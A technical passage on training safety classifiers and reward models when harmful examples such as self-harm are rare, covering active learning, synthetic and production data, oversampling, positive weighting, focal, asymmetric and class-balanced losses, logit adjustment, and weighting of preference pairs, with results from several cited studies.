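Developers can find examples of rare harms faster if they use an early version of the classifier to choose which texts annotators label, a method called active learning. Markov and colleagues scored a large random sample of OpenAI's production traffic with their latest model and then selected texts in three ways. They picked some at random, which kept part of the data representative, and others at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category. They also used uncertainty sampling, which takes the texts whose scores are closest to 0.5.

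Uncertainty sampling is meant to select the texts that would change the model most. The gradient of binary cross-entropy with respect to a head's logit is $p - t$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $t$ is the label. A confirmed positive with $p = 0.98$ therefore gives a gradient of magnitude 0.02, while one with $p = 0.5$ gives 0.5. Sampling texts that score above a threshold yields more positives, but the head has already learned to recognize many of them.

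To test the method, Markov and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 labelled public texts. They used it to score 500,000 production texts, had about 2,000 of those labelled, and retrained the model. They ran three such rounds with active learning and three with random sampling. Self-harm made up 1.85% of the texts selected by active learning, against 0.09% of the random ones, and threatening hate made up 0.67%, against 0.03%. In about 6,000 new labels, that is roughly 111 self-harm texts instead of five, and 40 threatening texts instead of two. About 40% of the texts selected by active learning had at least one undesired label, against 3.4% of the random ones. On a validation set of about 5,500 production texts, active learning improved the AUPRC more than random sampling did in every category, by up to ten times in the rare ones.

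The exact multipliers are uncertain, because the random arm's rate for self-harm rests on about five texts. A true rate of 0.04% would produce five or more positives in 6,000 texts about one time in ten, so the two rates in the paper may differ only by chance. The overall pattern is more certain, since active learning found at least ten times as many positives in each of the eight categories.

The study's model is a text classifier rather than a reward model, although it has a shared backbone and a separate head for each category. The gain in positives per label should carry over to reward models, because it depends only on having a rough score and a large unlabelled pool. A reward model's developer can enlarge the pool by sampling more responses to risky prompts. But the study has no helpfulness head, so it doesn't show how the extra harm labels affect performance on a main objective. Its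 traffic also did not change in response to the classifier, whereas an assistant changes during reinforcement learning, so positives collected from an earlier version may not resemble the failures of a later one.

### Harms that the score misses

Suppose the hypothetical self-harm head scores the 95,000 unchecked responses with the 80% recall and 40% precision it had at the middle threshold. It flags 1,900 responses, of which 760 are harmful. Checking all 1,900 would add those 760 to the known positives, making sixteen times as many as before, whereas checking 1,900 random responses would add about nineteen. But the head misses 190 harmful responses among the 93,100 it did not flag, and 1,900 random checks there would find only about four. Each of those four is more useful for training than a flagged positive, because the head scored it as safe and its gradient is therefore large.

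If the missed responses are of a particular kind, repeated rounds of score-based selection will keep missing them. *NodeSyn* (2026), which presents a method for generating test queries on sensitive topics, offers some evidence that this happens with self-harm. One guard model (a classifier that screens prompts or responses) rated 13.69% of human-written self-harm queries as safe, but 56.35% of NodeSyn's more contextual ones. The paper's hypothesis is that guard models recognise explicit content better than indirect content. Some of the contextual queries may also have been milder, which would raise the figure too.

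Labelling errors are also harder to notice when positives are rare. Markov and colleagues found that auditing random labels was not very informative, since annotators and auditors agreed on the abundant safe texts. For each category, they instead audited ten texts that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model scored above 50%. The first ten reveal annotators' false positives, and the second ten give an idea of what annotators missed.

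### Searching by topic

A developer without a usable classifier can search by source or keyword. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) built a moderation classifier for Singlish, the English creole of Singapore, from 8.9 million forum comments. They drew 69,000 texts from threads on controversial topics or containing offensive words, and another 69,000 at random from the rest. Three language models labelled the texts. The search worked for rude language, with 7,295 positives for toxicity, but produced only 153 for violence, 101 for harassment and 82 for self-harm, which suggests that controversial threads are a poor source of self-harm examples.

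Foo and Khoo trained three kinds of classifier on the same frozen text features, and the simplest, a linear ridge classifier, did best in every category. On self-harm, which had few positives, it reached an AUPRC of 0.507, compared with 0.286 for a small neural network. The gap was much smaller on toxicity, which had almost ninety times as many positives (0.827 compared with 0.802). The self-harm scores are rough because the test set, 15% of the data, held only about twelve self-harm texts.

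*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) took positive examples from a more suitable source than its predecessor, adding 924 posts from a data set built around Reddit forums on suicide and depression. It also removed near-duplicates and some of the safe texts and examples of frequent harms, which left 26,207 texts, 13% of them unsafe. On a Singlish benchmark, the new classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.1, against 58.4 for an updated version of the original. The text features and the heads changed too, so the gain can't be credited to the data alone.

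### Choosing which rules to check

When a developer has many safety rules, someone must also decide which of them to apply to each response. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, choose five rules out of 100 for each pair of responses. Let $\psi_i$ be a judge model's score, from 0 to 1, for how well a response follows rule $u_i$. Each rule's priority is

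$$d_i = \big|\psi_i(x,y_A) - \psi_i(x,y_B)\big| + \gamma\,\text{sim}(x,u_i)$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how closely the rule's topic matches the prompt and $\gamma$ sets how much that counts. The five rules with the highest priority decide which response is safer.

Computing $d_i$ directly would require scores on all 100 rules, so Li, Gao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model, the Rule Adapter, to predict the five rules from the text. They used it to label 1,000 pairs, averaging the judge's scores on the five chosen rules, and fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model on these pairs to produce RAMO. Training the adapter took some three million rule scores, from about 5,000 prompts with six responses each, while scoring the 1,000 pairs on every rule would have taken 200,000. The adapter therefore saves work only if developers reuse it on much larger data sets,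 as its designers intend.

RAMO scored 95.1 on RewardBench's safety category, compared with 92.7 for the model it started from, 93.3 with five random rules and 93.9 with all 100. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that an assistant should decline to answer, where accuracy rose from 77.2% to 91.2%. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2%. The same thing happened when Li, Gao and colleagues relabelled 5,000 pairs of human preference data. With the new labels, accuracy was 90.1% on the questions to decline, up from 72.8% with the human labels, but 89.6% on the harmless prompts, down from 94.0%.

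They also prove that choosing the rules with the largest score gaps maximises the information that the labels carry about the true preference. The proof assumes that a larger gap means a more reliable verdict, but a judge can give a large gap and still be wrong. The bigger limitation for a multi-head model is that the method favours rules on which the two responses' scores differ. If both responses encourage self-harm to the same degree, the gap is zero and the adapter may skip the rule. Skipping it doesn't affect the comparison, but a self-harm head would lose two positive examples.

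### Public and synthetic positives

Examples can also come from outside the developer's own traffic. Markov and colleagues compared three training sets: about 90,000 public texts, those texts plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and both of these plus 60,000 labelled production texts. The table gives the AUPRC on production traffic for their baseline training method.

| Category | Public | With synthetic | With production |
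|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Hate (all) | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |

Production data improved self-harm detection by far the most. The small gain from synthetic data may understate how much such data can help, because Markov and colleagues designed much of that set to correct errors on hateful content. For example, they paired an insult aimed at an ethnic group with the same insult aimed at a blanket, so that the model would not flag a text for the insult or the group alone. Hate detection did improve. The self-harm scores may also be noisy, because at a rate of 0.09%, a random validation set of 5,500 texts would contain about five self-harm texts.

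When labelled production data are scarce, unlabelled production data can replace part of them. Markov and colleagues added a small network that compares features from public and production texts, and trained the backbone to make those features similar. When all the labelled data were public, this raised the score for self-harm, which has few labels, from 0.063 to 0.281. Once labelled production texts were included, the self-harm score rose only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the score for hate, which has many labels, fell from 0.843 to 0.818.

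For self-harm, the developers began with text from GPT-3. A template specified details such as the narrator, type of text and writing level, and could forbid the phrase "self-harm" so that the classifier would not learn to depend on it. Annotators labelled the output. For categories that stayed rare, the developers later gave the generator a few real positive examples and again sent its output to annotators, which brought a clear improvement.

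Markov and colleagues made their classifier worse by adding synthetic texts without having annotators label them. They generated twice as many of these texts as they had labelled ones and assigned each label from the prompt, so any text written in answer to a request for harmful content counted as harmful. They suspect that the wrong labels added noise to data that was already good, and they note that studies with better results usually started from only a handful of labels.

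Tan and colleagues had similar trouble with machine translation. They translated Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil to fill gaps in those languages, but on one Tamil benchmark F1 was 23.1 with the translations and 50.9 with the Singlish comments alone. After a manual review, they suspect that the translating model often removed the toxicity, which would leave harmless text with a harmful label. Real local comments helped most in their tests. Training on them alone gave an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English data alone and 81.5 for the two together.

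Synthetic data are more useful when they include harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. Without them, a model may learn to treat a word or phrase as harmful in itself. In one public data set that Markov and colleagues used, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, and their model then flagged the phrase even when it appeared alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for harmful prompts, generates harmful prompts together with matched harmless ones on the same sensitive subject. Of its 1.26 million records, 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to harmful, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts.

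### Training sets with a chosen base rate

Recent guard models train on a much higher share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) aimed for a fixed ratio of safe, unsafe and borderline examples, and sampled across nine types of risk so that common types would not dominate. *StepGuard* (2026), which covers the actions of AI agents, uses equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples.

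| Training data | Examples | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 26,207 | 13% |
| *HaloGuard 1.0* (including test data) | 1,259,451 | 35% |
| Liu and colleagues | 811,897 | 39%, plus 6% borderline |
| *StepGuard* | 7,000 | 50% |

A dataset can be balanced overall and still have few examples of some subtypes. In Liu and colleagues' data, only 1.35% of prompts use an attack technique to get around an assistant's safeguards. *CHILLGuard* (2026), a guard model for Chinese, goes beyond overall balance by sampling its 31 harm categories at roughly equal rates. However, 16% of examples are unsafe in one of its sources and 57% in another, so a model could again learn to recognise the source instead of the harm. *Protect* (2025) describes a 24% share of toxic examples as mirroring real-world prevalence, but all the undesired categories together made up 3.4% of OpenAI's random sample.

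### Repeating known positives

A developer who can't find or generate more positives can repeat the ones already in the data. This is oversampling, and it changes the base rate that the head learns. If each positive appears $c$ times, the head learns the probability $\tilde p$ instead of the true $p$, where

$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} = c\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With 20 copies of each of the fifty self-harm positives, the positive rate in the checked data rises from 1% to 16.8%, and a response with a 10% chance of being harmful gets a predicted probability of 69%. Discarding 19 of every 20 negatives has the same effect. The responses keep the same ranking by predicted probability, and the developer can correct the probabilities afterwards because the factor of 20 is known.

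On average, repeating a positive 20 times gives the same gradient as multiplying its loss by 20. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence for training on the full data set at every step, but shows that the two methods differ with small batches. A random batch of 100 self-harm labels contains one positive on average, and 37% of batches contain none. With a positive weight of 20, the positives' contribution varies between batches, from 0 to 20 to 40. With oversampling, a batch contains about 17 positives and almost never fewer than five.

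Li, Xu and colleagues compared weighting with oversampling in machine translation, using 56 million sentence pairs for Czech and 600,000 for Romanian, a ratio of about 93 to 1. The variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 with weighting and 0.62 with oversampling. The model also learned Romanian faster with oversampling, although both methods reached the same validation loss given enough training. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) likewise reports that resampling did better in regression, classification and reinforcement learning experiments.

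The faster learning brings a greater risk of memorisation. In the translation experiments, heavy oversampling caused the model to overfit the small language before it had finished improving on the large one. If fifty harmful responses are each copied twenty times, the model sees each one 20 times per pass through the data, and a large backbone can learn their wording without learning what makes them harmful. Copies must also stay out of the test set, because a model that had memorised them would score well on them.

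Cooldown, a remedy from Li, Xu and colleagues, oversamples small languages heavily in the first half of training and returns to the natural proportions in the second. Compared with using natural proportions throughout, it raised translation quality for small languages by 3.1 BLEU points and lowered it for large languages by 0.2. Constant oversampling helped small languages about as much, but large languages scored 1.5 points lower than with Cooldown. Languages with tens of thousands of sentences have far more data than a harm with fifty examples, so Cooldown may not stop a model from memorising those fifty.

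Developers can also repeat the examples that a model gets wrong, whatever their label. Liu and colleagues repeated examples that their model had misjudged in all three attempts, adding written reasoning to the training targets. Average F1 rose only from 0.860 to 0.864. It rose from 0.702 to 0.818 on Sorry-Bench, which contains only unsafe prompts. But it fell from 0.936 to 0.867 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. The model had apparently become more likely to flag any prompt. A later round of training on pairs of correct and incorrect judgements raised F1 on XSTest back to 0.929.

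Oversampling in a multi-task reward model repeats the whole example, including its helpfulness rating. In the invented data set, the fifty self-harm responses would go from 0.05% of the helpfulness labels to 1%. If annotators had rated some of them as very helpful, the helpfulness head would train on those ratings 20 times as often. Masking the helpfulness label on the extra copies prevents this, as does using a positive weight on the self-harm label instead of oversampling.

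## Giving more weight to rare positives within one label

With a positive weight $\alpha$, the cross-entropy loss on one harm label becomes

$$L_{\text{CE}}^{(\alpha)} = -\big[\alpha\, t_k \log p_k + (1-t_k)\log(1-p_k)\big]$$

The usual choice is inverse frequency, which sets $\alpha$ to the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. In the invented data set that is 4,950/50, or 99, so the fifty positives carry the same total weight as all the negatives. OpenAI found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts, and at that rate the rule gives a weight of 2,499.

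This rule is meant to lower the balanced error, which *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) defines as the average of the error rates on each class. A head that always predicts "safe" has an error rate of 1% on the checked responses but a balanced error of 50%. Balanced error counts one missed harmful response as much as 99 false alarms, a ratio that comes from the counts in the data and not from any judgement about harm. A developer who would accept ten false alarms to catch one more harmful response should use a weight of 10, however rare the harm is.

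A large weight also affects the shared backbone. If labels otherwise count equally, one self-harm positive with a weight of 99 counts almost as much as all the helpfulness ratings in a batch of 100 responses. Many training programs cap the length of the gradient, and in such a batch the cap shrinks the helpfulness part too. The weight of 99 also raises the total weight of the self-harm labels from 5,000 to 9,900, so it partly acts as a head weight.

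### How the weight shifts the predicted risk

A positive weight of $\alpha$ shifts the predicted risk just as $\alpha$ copies of each positive would. Suppose a share $p$ of a group of similar responses is harmful and the head predicts the probability $q$ for all of them. The average weighted loss is $-[\alpha p \log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)]$. Its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $\alpha p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which gives

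$$q = \frac{\alpha p}{\alpha p + 1 - p}$$

With a weight of 99, a response with a true risk of 1% gets a score of 50%, and one with a true risk of 10% gets 92%. In terms of the logit, the number that the head outputs before the sigmoid, the shift is a constant:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\alpha$$

Subtracting $\ln 99$ (about 4.60) from every logit therefore restores the true probabilities. The correction matters when a developer reads the score as a probability, sets a threshold on it or merges it into a reward.

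The formula assumes that the head has reached the minimum of the weighted loss. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) drops a related assumption for image classifiers. It corrects by the average probability the trained model gives each class, instead of the class frequencies in the training data. On two image collections with many rare classes, this correction raised the results of each of six existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The equivalent check for a self-harm head is to average its corrected scores over a random sample of responses and compare the result with the known positive rate.

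### Fewer effective labels and costlier mistakes

Like inverse probability weights, a positive weight makes averages noisier. The effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as precise, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2} = \frac{(50\times 99 + 4{,}950)^2}{50\times 99^2 + 4{,}950} = 198$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight of label $i$. Weighted averages over the 5,000 labels, including the average gradient, are thus about as precise as averages over 198 equally weighted labels. The weighting discards no information about the fifty positives, but they now carry half of the total weight, so their individual quirks affect the head much more. With a weight of 20, the effective sample size would be about 1,400.

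Mislabelled positives do more damage for the same reason. Suppose the checked data include 50 similar harmless responses that urge the user to call a crisis line, and an annotator has marked one of them as harmful by mistake. Without a weight, the head would learn a risk of 2% for the group. With a weight of 99, it learns 67%. Subtracting 4.60 from the logit brings the score back to 2% if the head has fitted the group exactly, but it can't undo the wrong label's effect on the backbone during training. The opposite mistake, a harmful response marked safe, gets a weight of only 1. Re-checking all fifty responses marked harmful before training takes little time and removes the errors that would do the most damage.

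### Discounting near-duplicates

Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that inverse frequency overstates how much more a model learns from a large class, because many of its examples nearly repeat one another. They suppose that a class contains $N$ distinct kinds of example. Each new example either falls among the kinds already covered and adds nothing, or adds one. The expected number of kinds covered by $n$ examples is then

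$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{N-1}{N}$$

and each class gets a weight proportional to $1/E_n$. This "effective number" describes overlap between examples, and Cui and colleagues point out that it is unrelated to the effective sample size of statistics.

With $\beta = 0.999$, the fiftieth self-harm positive adds 0.95 to the effective number of positives, but the last of the 4,950 negatives adds only 0.007 to the effective number of negatives. The positive weight is the effective number of negatives divided by the effective number of positives.

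| $\beta$ | Distinct kinds, $N$ | Effective positives | Effective negatives | Positive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 39.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 48.8 | 993 | 20 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 49.9 | 3,904 | 78 |
| approaching 1 | unlimited | 50 | 4,950 | 99 |

Cui and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, after removing most images of some classes. When the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, the best class-balanced loss lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 29.6% to 25.4%, but on CIFAR-100 only from 61.7% to 60.4%. Too large a $\beta$ raised the error on CIFAR-100. At a ratio of 200 to 1, the error was 65.2% without weights and 74.5% with $\beta = 0.9999$, which is close to weighting by inverse frequency.

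These tests favor rare classes more than real use would, because CIFAR's test images are equally common in every class. In a reward model's traffic, nearly every response is harmless, so false alarms on harmless responses do far more harm in total. The rule also assumes the same $N$ for every class in a data set, because Cui and colleagues had no good way to estimate it for each class. But harmless responses are surely more varied than responses that encourage self-harm. If there were 10,000 kinds of harmless response and 1,000 kinds of harmful one, the weight would be 80 instead of 20. Cui and colleagues chose $\beta$ by trying several values on held-out data, but a developer with only ten test positives could hardly tell which value worked best.

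### Weighting by difficulty

Focal loss sets the weight of each example by how well the model already handles it. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that search an image for objects, where vast numbers of easy background regions can overwhelm the few regions that contain something. If $u$ is the probability that the head gives to the correct label, the loss is

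$$L_{\text{focal}} = -(1-u)^{\gamma}\log u$$

With $\gamma = 2$, focal loss reduces the loss on a harmless response that the head scores at 1% risk to one ten-thousandth of its original value, while a harmful response with the same score keeps 98% of its loss. A harmful response that the head scores at 90% keeps only 1%, so focal loss also down-weights rare positives once the head gives them a high score.

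In Cui and colleagues' experiments, focal loss alone did almost nothing for rare classes. On CIFAR-10 with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, its error was between 29.6% and 30.4%, depending on $\gamma$, compared with about 29.6% for the ordinary losses. Cui and colleagues note that the number of examples in a class is not directly related to their difficulty, and that extra weight on hard examples can favour mislabelled ones. A mislabelled response counts as hard until the head learns the wrong label.

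Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, address images that can carry many labels, of which only a few apply to any one image. Multi-label harm data have the same structure. *SIDE* (2025), which uses the loss to train interpretable image classifiers, explains that focal loss suits such data less well because it treats positives and negatives alike. The frequent negatives can still dominate, and the rare positives lose part of their gradient. Asymmetric loss gives the two kinds separate exponents and ignores negatives with very low scores. In the form that *An Asymmetric Contrastive Loss for Handling Imbalanced Datasets* (2022) gives, the loss on a positive and on a negative is

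$$L^{+} = -(1-p)^{\gamma_+}\log p, \qquad L^{-} = -(p_m)^{\gamma_-}\log(1-p_m), \qquad p_m = \max(p-m,\,0)$$

With $\gamma_+ = 0$, $\gamma_- = 4$ and a margin $m$ of 0.05, a harmless response with a score of 3% contributes nothing to the loss. A harmless response with a score of 30% has a loss of 0.001, compared with 0.36 under ordinary cross-entropy, while a harmful response with the same score keeps its full loss of 1.20.

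Ben-Baruch and colleagues add that the loss discards examples that may be mislabelled. With the settings above, a response labelled "safe" that the head scores as 99.9% likely to be harmful has a gradient of 0.026 on its logit, compared with 0.999 under cross-entropy. The small gradient helps if the annotator missed a real harm, but if the response is harmless, it leaves a confident false alarm almost uncorrected. With $\gamma_+ = 0$, the loss does not down-weight harmless responses that annotators marked as harmful.

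Focal and asymmetric losses also distort the predicted risk. The next table gives the score that minimises each loss for a group of responses with a known true risk. The figures are calculated from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

| True risk | Weight 20 | Weight 99 | Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | Asymmetric, settings above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 7% | 22% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% | 15% | 32% |
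| 10% | 69% | 92% | 31% | 48% |
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 50% | 68% |

All four losses keep the ranking of responses. A developer can reverse the shift in the two positive-weight columns by subtracting a constant from the logit. Focal and asymmetric loss pull scores towards the middle of the scale, which no single constant can reverse, so the developer has to invert the formula numerically or fit a correction on a random sample of labelled responses.

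### Adjusting the logit instead of the loss

Menon and colleagues' method leaves the weights equal and moves the logits. For one label with positive rate $\pi$, the adjusted logit is

$$r' = r - \tau \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\tau$ is a tuning factor, normally 1. With a positive rate of 1%, this adds 4.60 to every logit. It is the correction for a positive weight run backwards. A head trained with a weight of 99 needs 4.60 subtracted to give the true risk, and a head trained without a weight needs 4.60 added to give the score that the weight would have produced. Menon and colleagues trace the idea to older statistical practice, including work by King and Zeng in 2001 on logistic regression with rare events.

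For a single yes-or-no label, a developer can get the same scores as a well-fitted weighted head by adding a constant to each logit after training. This doesn't affect the main objective during training, because the weight isn't used to train the helpfulness head or the backbone. It also doesn't help the head tell harmful responses from harmless ones, since adding the same number to every logit cannot change their order.

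The adjustment can also go into the training loss. The program then computes the cross-entropy on $\sigma\big(r + \tau\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\big)$ and uses $r$ alone for scoring. Menon and colleagues expect no difference between the two versions for simple models such as a linear head, but a deep network may settle on a different solution. Adjusting the loss also means that a new head with a logit of zero starts training at a predicted risk of 1% instead of 50%. At 50%, the 4,950 negatives would produce a large initial loss, which can make training unstable. Cui and colleagues get a similar effect by setting the head's starting bias according to an assumed class frequency.

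On the version of CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 100 to 1, Menon and colleagues report a balanced error of 27.2% for ordinary training, 22.6% with the adjustment after training and 22.3% with the adjustment in the loss. Tuning $\tau$ lowered the error with the adjustment after training to 19.1%. They attribute this improvement to the poor calibration of neural networks. On iNaturalist, which contains photographs of thousands of species, both adjustments reduced the balanced error from 38.7% to about 34%.

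They warn against using both versions together, because a network trained with the adjustment already predicts balanced probabilities and a further shift would distort them. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows a similar problem when logit adjustment is combined with balanced sampling. On CIFAR-100, logit adjustment alone gave 62.4% accuracy on the common classes and 26.1% on the rarest. Adding balanced sampling raised accuracy on the rarest classes to 31.4% but cut it to 48.7% on the common ones. A developer who copies each self-harm positive 20 times and also applies a weight of 99 makes the same mistake, giving each original positive an effective weight of 1,980.

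### Better detection or more flags

Higher recall on a rare label can come from better features or just from a lower threshold, and precision helps distinguish them. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) compares six losses on large models of gene activity in individual cells, where some classes are rare. Averaged over nine settings, class-balanced loss raised recall on the rare classes by 0.054 and precision by 0.031 over plain cross-entropy. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six, so most of its gain came from predicting rare classes more often. Results on the common classes varied much less between the losses. This is encouraging for class-balanced weights on large pretrained models, although classifying cells is very different from judging responses.

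Changing the threshold cannot supply information that the positive examples lack. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) reports that networks trained on a version of ImageNet with many rare classes had both higher training error on those classes and a larger gap between training error and error on new data. That gap persists whatever the mix of classes at test time. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that logit adjustment assumes a class's training examples are distributed like those the model will see later, which is seldom true when there are only a handful of examples.

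Changing the network sometimes helps where changing the loss does not. *CoGate-LSTM* (Mohammad, 2025) describes a small classifier for the Jigsaw data set of toxic comments, in which threats and severe toxicity are rare. A gate in the network compares each word's features with a learned toxicity pattern and amplifies those that match. The classifier's F1, averaged over the labels, was 0.881, 6.9 points above that of a fine-tuned BERT, an older and much larger language model. Relative to BERT, F1 rose by 71% on severe toxicity, 33% on threats and 28% on identity hate. Mohammad credits the gate, so the result is not evidence for any weighting scheme. F1 also depends on the classification threshold, so part of the gap could come from the models using different thresholds.

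### Weights that wear off

A weight on positives may stop mattering if training goes on long enough. When the head scores a positive correctly with a large logit $z$, the loss is about $e^{-z}$. A weight of 99 changes this to $99e^{-z} \approx e^{-(z-4.6)}$, so the logit must be 4.6 higher to give the same loss as without the weight. Once a network classifies all its training data correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by making every logit larger in magnitude, and the fixed 4.6 becomes small relative to the logits.

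Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested weighting on networks that tell cats from dogs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had any clear effect. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, compared with 78% for networks trained with the same weight but different random starting values. The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, because the networks could fit those labels too.

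Removing examples did have a lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton removed most of the images of one animal, the networks favoured the other, and weighting the loss did not correct this. According to the theory behind their study, this happens because a linear classifier that can separate the data moves towards the boundary with the widest margin. The position of that boundary depends on where the nearest examples lie, not on their weights. Copying positives therefore wouldn't have a lasting effect either, but discarding negatives can. In the invented data, discarding negatives would mean losing examples that teach the head not to flag harmless responses.

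Their test on a language model is closer to reward modelling. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning, and the effect of the weights faded again. But with the more extreme weights, the model's predictions took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reward models train for even fewer. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a family of open language models, reports one pass for its reward model, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used two in *Skywork-Reward*. A positive weight probably still has an effect after so little training. But neither answer was rare in the BERT test, and a large backbone may fit fifty positives much sooner than thousands.

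The effect can also fade with a frozen backbone. A linear head with 4,096 weights can separate almost any labelling of 5,000 responses, so the positive weight $\alpha$ may not matter if the solver runs to completion without a penalty on large head weights. Byrd and Lipton found that this penalty, L2 regularisation, restores part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not. The influence of $\alpha$ then depends on the strength of the penalty, and they know of no principled way to choose the two together.

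Later work supports the finding and narrows it. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of the experiments and got consistent results. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights affect how fast a linear model converges on separable data, so they matter whenever training stops early. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit of weights after a limited number of steps depends on how they change the margin and how well they match the training data to the data of interest.

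A developer therefore cannot assume the full shift of 4.60 for the self-harm head. If the weight's effect has faded and the developer subtracts 4.60 anyway, a true risk of 50% becomes a score of 1%.

### Preference pairs have no positive class

In a comparison, one response always wins and the other always loses. Swapping their order changes nothing in the Bradley–Terry loss, so there is no rare class whose loss a developer could multiply. What can be rare is the kind of pair, such as one about self-harm among thousands about cooking or code. The weight then belongs to the whole pair:

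$$L = \frac{\sum_i \omega_i L_{\text{BT}}^{(i)}}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

*PVminerLLM2* (2026) trains a language model on preference pairs to extract information from patients' messages. In its preference loss, each example gets the weight of the rarest category it contains, smoothed using Cui and colleagues' effective number. If 50 pairs concern self-harm and 90,000 concern only helpfulness, weighting by inverse frequency would give a self-harm pair 1,800 times the weight of a helpfulness pair. The effective number with $\beta = 0.999$ reduces that ratio to about 20.

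Giving one kind of pair more weight does not distort the predicted preference, as long as the weight is the same whichever response wins. If annotators prefer the safer of two responses 70% of the time, multiplying the loss by 20 for both outcomes leaves the best prediction at 70%, so no correction is necessary. Multiplying the loss by 5 only when the safer response wins raises the best prediction to 92%, by the same formula as for a positive weight.

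Imbalance between kinds of preference can bias the learned reward even when no class is rare. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), one group's preferences supplied ten times as much data as the others'. When the reward learned from these data dominated training, the agents stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that suited the majority. But a concern that appears in only a small minority of pairs could be outweighed, as the minority tasks were.

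Some methods use single responses marked good or bad and compare each reward with a reference point, so they again have a positive class. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) notes that the usual reference point, the average reward in a batch, moves towards the average for the more common label. If good responses average 2 and bad ones −1, the reference point is 0.5 in a balanced batch but −0.97 when only 1% are good. The paper instead tracks the average rewards of good and bad responses separately and uses their midpoint, which stays at 0.5 at any ratio.

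The *InternLM2 Technical Report* adapts focal loss to pairs. With $P = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, its ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\big(1 - 2\max(0,\,P - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)^{\gamma}\log P, \qquad \gamma = 2$$

A pair that the model ranks wrongly keeps its full loss. A pair that it ranks correctly keeps 64% of its loss at $P = 0.6$ and 1% at $P = 0.95$. The stated purpose is to stop the many easy pairs from dominating training on 2.4 million comparisons.

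However, rare pairs can be easy to rank, and the focal ranking loss then reduces their weight. For example, a model may need only a few examples to learn to rank an answer that offers help above one that openly encourages self-harm. At $P = 0.95$, the loss removes 99% of that pair's weight. Two equally good explanations of a tax rule are hard to rank because annotators disagree about them, and at $P = 0.6$ such pairs lose only a third of their weight. If the data contain few self-harm pairs and many pairs like the tax explanations, the loss shrinks the safety share further.

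Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared several losses on RewardBench, using about 82,000 pairs and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma backbone.

| Loss | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| Focal | 93.6 | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| InternLM2's ranking loss | 93.4 | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 |
| Squared error with a margin | 92.3 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 |
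| Cross-entropy on single responses | 87.6 | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 |

Both focal versions left the safety result unchanged and did slightly worse on ordinary chat. Cross-entropy, which treats every chosen response as a positive and every rejected one as a negative, gained two points on safety and lost 21 on chat. It forces responses to different prompts onto one scale, even though a rejected answer to an easy question may be better than a chosen answer to a hard one. About 8% of the pairs came from a safety data set, so the comparison doesn't test a very rare harm.

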